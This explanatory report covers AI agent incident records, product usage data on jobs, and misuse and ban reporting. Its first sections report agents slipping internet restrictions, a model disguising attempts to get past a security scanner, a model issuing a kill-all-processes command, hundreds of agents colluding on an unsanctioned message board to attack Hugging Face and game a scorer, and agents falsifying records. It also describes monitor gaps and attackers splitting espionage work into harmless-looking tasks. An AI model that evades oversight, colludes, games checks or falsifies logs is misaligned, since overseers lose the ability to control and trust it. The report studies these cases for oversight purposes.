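The incidents also led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. On August 18, OpenAI said that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and its early judgement that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the attack caused. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and, by October, had cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

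Press accounts disagree about what prompted OpenAI's next pause, in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent that got past limits on its internet access during a training run on September 20. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

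### A near miss that OpenAI caught

One near miss involved an OpenAI model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored use by the company's staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed.

In one evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, where earlier models had given up, and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission,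 but six later record entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced in an outside company's test.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised its next attempt to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

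Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but that command timed out before taking effect. A log that recorded only harm would omit this case, even though only luck prevented harm.

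OpenAI's response is a good example of what near-miss records are for. The company turned the failures into tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of incidents, the length of the pause or the share of misconduct the new monitor caught. It also notes that a model won't always repeat its misconduct in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

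OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That assurance applied to one model's internal use under the new monitor, while the attack came from a cyber evaluation that the reasoning monitors did not cover. A reader could easily have thought the assurance applied to the whole company.

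### What six days at OpenAI could establish

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, come onto its premises to investigate the attack. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned and what they could not check.

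The investigators established with some confidence that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could also read the agents' raw chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas The Decoder had described the goal as stealing test solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its tasks.

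The extra visits mattered because they gave the investigators better data. At first, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by looking for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search, some of which were also in the earlier set. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have had a less detailed account based on a narrower sample.

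The investigators still could not run the research model, and they had to ask OpenAI for infrastructure data instead of collecting it themselves. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% of transcripts contained records that the agents had deliberately falsified in small, obvious experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. Because transcripts were often millions of tokens long, the investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read.

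Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had gone. They examined events only up to July 13, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI could redact non-public information and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators saw no other redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment.

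Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The critics want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Such powers would have helped with the questions the agreement excluded and with the dates, but less with the incomplete transcripts, which a legal order cannot restore, or with the shortage of time to read them.

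METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents as well. Anthropic said the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information with METR, which should make it easier to check whether the four incidents were part of a wider pattern.

### Public counts of incidents

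The best-known public count is METR's list of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for the risk report it published in May, before the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

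METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. It also selected its 18 test cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could catch all of them. The falsified records at OpenAI in July, though small in scale, make that conclusion less reassuring than it was in May.

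After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or closely review root-cause investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the misconduct disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. That seems reasonable for the most serious cases, since six days of investigation at OpenAI produced a detailed account of what the agents did but almost nothing on how training had led them to do it.

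Other public counts depend on what reaches the news or social media. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents together in an AI-written summary, so anyone counting entries would count several separate break-ins as one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X. According to Oracore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the centre found 698 scheming-related incidents, and the number rose 4.9-fold in six months. Some of that rise may reflect wider use of agents, or more people posting odd behaviour. Incidents inside companies would rarely appear on X.

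### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

A company that keeps two separate lists of incidents can use the overlap between them to estimate how many it missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second.

Suppose automated monitors log 40 incidents in a quarter, staff report 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The company has seen 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents. The monitors caught 10 of the 25 that staff reported, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all incidents, the 40 they logged are 40% of the total:

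total ≈ 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

About 45 incidents would then be on neither list. Because only 10 incidents are on both lists, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% interval of about 60 to 130.

The calculation assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. That is usually false, because both monitors and staff are more likely to catch conspicuous incidents. Suppose there were 200 incidents, 50 of them conspicuous and 150 subtle. The monitors log half of the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, or 25 + 15 = 40. Staff report 19 conspicuous and 6 subtle ones, or 25. If the monitors logged the staff-reported incidents at the same rates, they caught half of the 19 and a tenth of the 6, so about 10 incidents are on both lists. The company would have the same counts as before and would again estimate 100 incidents, half the true number.

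The estimate can also be too high. If staff don't bother to report what a monitor has already flagged, or if the monitors cover one part of the company and staff reports come mostly from another, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 200. Poor matching has the same effect, because two entries that describe one event in different words will look like two events. The company therefore has to decide in advance what counts as one incident, since the attack on Hugging Face could be recorded as one entry or 700.

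Wijk and colleagues used a similar check at OpenAI. They picked 100 random messages from the message board, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts by searching for use of the board, so an agent that communicated only by other means would have appeared in neither the board messages nor the transcripts. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, which they thought was a small minority.

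Anthropic's two searches could both have missed the same break-ins, because both looked for signs of internet access in the company's own stored transcripts. The first search found three break-ins and the second found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, all of them already found. That estimate leaves out any break-in whose transcript nobody kept. Reports from victims would make a better second list, since they don't depend on the company's records.

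A company could publish the numbers 40, 25 and 10 without revealing anything about its models or customers. Outsiders could then see how much the two lists overlap, but they would still have to ask how independent the lists were.

### Whether a long list counts against a company

Companies can object that publishing such numbers penalizes those that look hardest for incidents. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and records 60 of them, while another has 200 and records 20. The more careful company appears three times as bad, although it has half as many incidents. METR's public cases have this problem, since 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards. They show that Anthropic describes its models' misconduct in more detail than other companies do, but are poor evidence that its models misbehave more.

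Time to detection has the same bias. Anthropic's seven-month lag in detecting the January break-in is in the table above only because Anthropic went back and searched, and a company that never searches has no long lags to report. Not searching does less to improve a company's figure for how often a victim or another outsider reports an incident first, but that figure covers only harm that is visible from outside.

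Companies shouldn't be ranked by their counts, given this objection, but it is a weak reason to keep the counts private. A company could also publish how many transcripts it searched and what share of its agents' activity its monitors covered, to show how thoroughly it had looked. Even without comparisons, a count gives a minimum for the company that reports it, as Anthropic's four break-ins do for Anthropic.

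Disclosing an incident can even make a company look good. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst jokingly paraphrasing Anthropic's July announcement as a boast that it was "much better than OpenAI" because it "got 3". Anthropic urged caution about drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. Named victims could contradict a company that exaggerated for effect, but readers can't make that check while the victims remain unnamed.

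## Product usage data as evidence on adoption and jobs

A small share of the records on a developer's servers come from misbehaving agents, but most come from ordinary use, such as asking for recipes, editing letters and fixing code. Economists want these records because they could show, almost day by day, which work people are handing to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish summaries, mostly as shares of a total they don't disclose, but neither makes the conversations public.

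### What a company knows about its customers

A company that hosts a chatbot receives the text of every conversation, along with the time, the account, the subscription plan, the model that answered and the number of tokens it processed. If an employer pays for the account, the company also knows who the employer is and what it pays. The company could use these records to work out how much AI a particular law firm bought last month, how many of its staff used it and what kinds of tasks they used it for.

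The company knows less about results. If a model writes a program and runs the tests, the company can see whether they passed, but it can't see whether a client accepted a report or whether the firm using the model hired one fewer analyst as a result. It may not know the user's occupation either. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) says it can't conclusively identify users' jobs. Each company also sees only its own products, so somebody who drafts a contract in ChatGPT and checks it in Claude may look like a light user to both.

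### How conversations become percentages

Anthropic used to sample seven days of traffic for each report. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) used February 5 to 12, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the sample at one million conversations. Even a sample that large can be unrepresentative if it all comes from one week. The February week coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and a week in mid-April would have included the American tax deadline, when tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. Since the June edition, Anthropic has sampled some conversations every day.

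AI models then label the sample. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Anthropic also matches each conversation to a task and to the occupation that usually performs that task. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar process for Signals, its public dataset. Automated systems sort messages after OpenAI removes identifying details, so no employee has to read private conversations.

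Small categories are sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose 4% of messages are about programming, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but also labels 3% of all other messages as programming. The measured share will be 0.90 × 4% + 0.03 × 96%, or about 6.5%, which is over 60% too high. Assigning tasks to occupations can also mislead. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers probably use Claude for other things, so the share of management tasks is a poor guide to how many managers use it.

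Finally, the company combines the labels into figures for large groups. OpenAI doesn't report on very small groups, and it excludes users who said they were under 18 or opted out of having their chats used for training. It also adds a little random noise to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy, to limit what anyone can learn about one person. These protections can distort the results. For example, if people who handle confidential documents opt out more often than others, the published shares understate that kind of work.

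### Anthropic's Economic Index

The June 2026 edition covers Claude's chat service, the coding agent Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. It includes API traffic only from customers who connect to Anthropic directly. Among chat and Cowork conversations, 17% mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. Personal use rose from about 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

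Anthropic also reports that conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. But it gives token counts only as multiples of an average, so readers can't work out how much computing either kind of conversation uses or what it costs.

The newest part is a survey that Anthropic launched in April and linked to its usage records. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five, leaving about 9,700 people. About 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those, or roughly 4% of the whole sample, gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. People who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic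 about their own pay and job security.

Anthropic says the sample doesn't represent the general population. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey shows that a company can link usage records to personal answers without publishing anyone's chats. But it measured what people expect to happen to their jobs, so it can't show whether the optimists were right.

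### OpenAI's study and its successor

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI, whose economists wrote the paper with David Deming of Harvard, says the analysis used 1.5 million conversations, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common use at work, with 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to National Review, while only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming. The programming figure is weak evidence of AI's effect on programmers, because many of them use coding agents or company accounts that the study didn't cover.

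Signals has continued this work since February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on accounts generally managed by individuals. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably underrepresents business and technical use, and it covers organisations on a separate Enterprise Signals page. The first country-by-country release came in August. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as outside work. Images and other multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages.

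| | Economic Index, June 2026 | *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025 | Signals individual data, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business traffic left out | API traffic that doesn't go directly to Anthropic | Business accounts | Business accounts and Codex |
| Measure of volume | None, with tokens as multiples of an average | 700 million weekly users | Shares of messages, and country ranks for messages per person |
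| What it says about users | Occupation and gender for survey respondents | Education and occupation | Self-reported age, and gender guessed from first names |
| What outsiders can get | Aggregated results | A paper | Aggregated data to download under an open licence |

OpenAI released *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data. Economists can plot the figures differently or combine them with other statistics, but they can't reclassify the messages if they think OpenAI's categories are wrong.

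### Why a share needs a volume

A fall in coding's share of messages does not necessarily mean that people are using AI less to code. Suppose coding falls from 40% to 30% of messages over a year in which the total number of messages triples. The number of coding messages is then 2.25 times as high as before (0.30 × 3 ÷ 0.40). It would have fallen only if the total had grown by less than a third.

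Shares of messages also undercount work that people move to agents. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If a writer switches from chat to Claude Code, the message count falls by more than 90%, although the writer still gets a blog post. Signals excludes Codex, so a programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex would lower the share of programming messages while possibly using more AI.

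Country ranks have a similar weakness. OpenAI says the adoption gap between countries is closing, and supports this by showing which countries have climbed its ranking of messages per person. But a country could overtake several others by going from 10 messages per person to 15 while the leader goes from 100 to 130. The gap between them would have grown from 90 messages to 115, although the country would be slightly closer to the leader in relative terms.

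The companies do publish some totals, and public assessors depend on them. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems had "at least 700 million" weekly users, the same number OpenAI had given for ChatGPT alone. The wording is careful, since other companies' users could only add to the total, but the international panel had little choice except to rely on companies' own counts. OpenAI now says more than a billion people use ChatGPT. Without the number of messages per person, that figure doesn't show how much faster use has grown than the number of users.

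### Disputes over unwelcome findings

In December 2025, Wired cited four unnamed sources who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study and now works at METR. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

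Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to the executive in charge of global affairs, who handles the company's political relations. This reporting line explains why researchers might worry, but it doesn't show that anyone blocked a particular paper. None of these accounts identifies a specific finding that OpenAI suppressed.

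Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI publishes results that disappoint enthusiasts. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the ChatGPT study was "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains". Still, it's easier for a company to publish a modest estimate of its product's benefits than evidence that the product puts people out of work.

More economists could now face this pressure. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all hired leading academics, partly by offering better data than universities have. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review he hoped the companies didn't want economists just to promote their views or amplify the hype. A company could address some of this concern by announcing each study before its staff see the results, so outsiders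 would notice if one was never published.

The same bias can arise among companies that buy AI. A paper hosted by the American Economic Association notes that firms rarely share their data with researchers. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI are the least likely to share data, studies of individual firms will understate AI's harm to employment.

### What public sources can show

The US Census Bureau surveys firms, including those that have never bought an AI product. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same survey question. An AI company can't produce this figure because it has no records of firms that aren't its customers. But the survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with AI the same as a firm that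 has automated its call centre. Whoever answers for the firm may also not know about employees who use personal accounts at work.

The most-discussed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. If these workers made up 1.5% of all employees, the shortfall would be about 0.3% of total employment, which would hardly show in national totals. The finding is therefore compatible with Exame's observation that average unemployment in OECD countries is almost the same as when ChatGPT appeared.

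Economists disagree about why firms are hiring fewer junior staff. Employers may be giving AI the routine work that juniors used to do. They may also have hired too many people during the pandemic boom, or cut recruitment when borrowing became more expensive. Software companies would be prominent in all three explanations. Payroll records show that a firm hired fewer juniors, but not whether it used AI.

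The answer also depends on which jobs count as exposed. Fortune (2026) describes five measures that give different results. Two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, one uses human experts' judgement of what AI could do, one uses ChatGPT's own ratings, and one uses job advertisements that mention AI skills. Measures of what AI could do are systematically higher than those based on use. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, was an early measure of what AI could do, and The Argument cites it for the estimate that 19% of jobs could have at least half their tasks exposed. A job can therefore count as exposed under one measure but not another, without any change in the payroll records.

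Government surveys could in principle settle some of this, but they're too small to follow narrow groups closely. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) organised a letter in which leading economists noted that response rates to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the American unemployment rate, had fallen significantly over a decade. The government last enlarged the survey's sample in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households. If the sample contained 1,500 young workers in exposed jobs, chance alone could move that count by about 5% either way, enough to hide several months of gradual decline. Payroll companies have far more data, but their customers aren't a random selection of employers. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the payroll study who signed the letter, told HR Brew (2025) that private datasets are "not fully representative".

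### What linked records could test

Usage records show which employers bought AI, when, and for what tasks. Payroll records show whom employers hired and dismissed, and those workers' ages and pay. An economist with both could check whether junior hiring fell after employers adopted AI, and whether it fell more than at similar employers that didn't adopt AI.

Suppose firms that adopt AI employ 15% fewer junior staff after 18 months, and other firms employ 8% fewer. The seven-point difference is a first estimate of AI's effect, because the adopters' junior staff would probably have fallen by about 8% anyway. An economist would then look at the months before adoption. If the adopters were already cutting junior staff faster than the other firms, they may have bought AI as part of a plan to cut costs, and the seven points would exaggerate its effect.

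Records from a single AI company could make the effect look too small. If a third of the apparent non-adopters used a rival's product, with the same effect on hiring, the true non-adopters cut only 4.5% of their juniors, and the real effect is 10.5 percentage points. The economist would need data from several AI companies to correct this.

Usage records would also show how each employer used AI. If junior programmers' jobs disappeared at firms that handed whole coding tasks to AI, but not at firms that used it only for marketing copy, automation would be the likelier cause. If they disappeared equally at both, the cause was probably something else. An AI company could run an even better test by offering free business accounts to a random half of the firms on a waiting list and comparing hiring in the two halves a year later.

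In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its use of AI agents with its hiring and output. As agents spread, junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. But the study had no comparison firm without AI, and Anthropic is an unusual employer. A smaller share also does not necessarily mean fewer junior hires. If junior positions fell from 30% to 20% of hires while total hiring doubled, the company would be hiring a third more juniors than before.

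### Opening the data without exposing people

Companies have good reasons to keep conversations private. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their money, and removing their names isn't always enough to hide who they are. Linking conversations to other records makes it harder to protect people's identities, since a job title, a town and the date of a dismissal may together identify one person. Business customers expect their supplier not to reveal what they are working on. Publishing usage and prices by industry would also help rivals find customers.

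The tests above are still possible because economists don't need to read the conversations. They could use a table with one row per employer per month, giving the number of active users, the tokens they used and the mix of tasks. The commercial objection applies more strongly to this table, so it matters who holds it.

OpenAI has chosen to hold the data itself. In June it invited proposals for an Economic Research Exchange, which gives each selected project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and usage data under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI (2026) says it won't share conversation data "under any circumstances". Researchers control study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication through OpenAI's review process. This is an improvement on a public dashboard, but the review is its main weakness, given the dispute about OpenAI's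 own economists. The review would be more convincing if OpenAI could remove personal or confidential details within a fixed period but could not delay or block a finding.

A government statistical agency could hold the data instead. AI companies would send it the employer table, and its staff would match the table to payroll or tax records. Approved researchers would work inside the agency and take out only results that staff had checked for privacy. The agency could combine several AI companies' records without showing any company a competitor's figures. A January text from the American Economic Association (2026) lists public trust and independence from political influence among the principles for such agencies. Companies would have to trust the agency with their customers' data, and might refuse to take part unless a law required it.

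Federal plans are less ambitious. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026) reports that the administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would bring AI measurement together in a research hub. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* describes a Labor Department portal that would combine government and private data. It also describes new AI questions in the American Time Use Survey, due to begin in January 2027 and run for two years, which will show when people use AI and what else they do that day. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed adding three questions to the Current Population Survey, on whether people use AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. This would put data on adoption and employment in one public source, though without the detail of usage logs.

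New York's legislature has tried to get the information from employers. In June it passed a bill that would make firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded firms, report each year how many people they had hired or displaced because of AI (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July. Employers would have to estimate how many jobs they would have had without AI, which economists can't yet do. Firms could also understate the number to avoid bad publicity. Linked records would help check their answers.

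AI companies could take the much simpler step of publishing an index of total use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* already reports each language's share of users relative to its share in July 2023. If OpenAI reported total messages and tokens the same way, with the first month set to 100, anyone could tell whether a fall in coding's share of use meant less coding. Rivals would learn how fast ChatGPT use was growing but not how many messages it handled, and OpenAI already announces its user numbers.

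## Records of misuse and banned accounts

The logs that economists want to study also contain the work of fraudsters, hackers and propagandists. Frontier developers search their traffic for such misuse, ban accounts and publish selected cases in threat reports. These reports are some of the best public evidence on how criminals and governments use AI, but they don't show how common misuse is, and the companies probably don't know either.

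### From a flag to a published case

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs several classifiers at once, each a Claude model set up to look for one kind of violation. It also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

A flag rarely establishes that someone has misused a model, because many requests could be either innocent or criminal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples from this "gray zone". OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

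In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus so that it spread more easily and evaded immunity, work that can also serve vaccine research. Anthropic's staff were worried because a military institute would carry it out. They investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, told the authorities and other AI companies, and in September described the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

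### Why flags don't give the rate of misuse

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are serious misuse. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000

About one flag in 1,100 is a real case of misuse. At five minutes each, checking them all would take staff more than 8,000 hours, so the company needs a second filter. If that filter keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, staff receive 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a novelist's questions about poisons, especially if the company built them from the same model.

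The number of flags depends little on the amount of misuse. If serious misuse rose tenfold, to 1,000 conversations, the classifier would raise about 100,900 flags instead of 100,090, an increase of less than 1%. If engineers halved the false-alarm rate, the number of flags would fall by almost half even if misuse stayed the same.

The company could try subtracting the false alarms it expects, but it would need to know their rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.1% when it was really 0.101%, it would estimate about 1,200 cases of serious misuse instead of 100.

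The company would also struggle to find out how many cases it had missed. In this example, ten are among the 99.9 million unflagged conversations, so staff who read a random million of them would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. In practice, a figure like 90% probably has to come from tests on examples that staff already know or have made up, and a competent attacker's requests may look quite different.

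### Why bans don't either

Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the number of accounts the company bans, in updates dated February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The total fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's totals for banned accounts can include more than misuse. Its help page says it also bans people for creating an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service, so a student who gets round the regional block to do homework can be counted alongside an extortionist. The two 2025 updates mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 ones add the terms of service and the rules on regions, so the later totals may include bans that the earlier ones left out. The eightfold rise in the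 last six months therefore doesn't mean misuse rose eightfold.

The number of banned accounts also differs from the number of people behind them. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, partly to collect answers for training its own models. A single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. A count of bans gives Moonshot's network thousands of times more weight than that subscriber. But the account pools whose sizes Anthropic gives for four Chinese companies total only about 12,000, or 0.1% of the 11.4 million, so most of the rise has no published explanation.

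The appeals figures don't show how often Anthropic bans accounts wrongly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but 0.4% of the bans. If wrongful bans were as common among people who didn't appeal, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably much lower, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban. But it could be higher than 42,000, because some people with a good case will have given up and Anthropic decides the appeals itself.

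### What the threat reports select

OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025. It also publishes reports on single subjects, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two clusters of accounts. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The August 2025 edition covers extortion, a North Korean employment fraud and the sale of ransomware by a criminal with only basic coding skills. Anthropic mentions a tracker that Google published in 2026 on attempts to copy its models' abilities.

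Companies pick interesting misuse cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." A reader who treated them as representative would overestimate how sophisticated the average misuser is.

| Missing figure | What companies publish instead | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | Selected cases, and one 30-day sweep by Anthropic | How much traffic the company searched, and how well |
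| Error rates | Appeals and overturned bans | How many flags were wrong and how much misuse went unseen |
| Repeat offenders | Single examples | What share of banned groups come back |
| Sensitive cases | Five biology cases without countries or institutions | Whether the company left other cases out altogether |

The sweep in the first row looked at activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. It is one of the few published results that include harmless cases as well as worrying ones, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 it considered worrying.

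Some banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again the following year. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days of the bans. A company that bans the same group three times may publish three successes even though the group never stopped.

Another weakness is that some estimates give a ratio without counts. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for fraud, which could mean 300 checks and 100 scams, or 3 million checks and 1 million scams. The real ratio may also be lower, because people who want to check a suspicious message usually say so, while scammers try to look like translators or marketing staff.

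European law requires some figures but not this kind of overview. Anthropic's report under the Digital Services Act covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and Anthropic says the official templates don't always suit such a service.

Anthropic also says that only one misuse case in its September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards may be part of the reason. For example, a researcher planning bird-flu experiments worked only with weaker models because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such requests on stronger ones. But the claim covers only the misuse that Anthropic found.

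### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code that turned out to be an espionage campaign. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying targets where it thought this appropriate. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

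The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Only the provider could have established this. A victim's security team might have found an intruder who used common open-source tools, but it couldn't have told from its logs how much of the work a model had done. Each victim would also have seen only its own break-in, while Anthropic could read the instructions given to the model in all of them.

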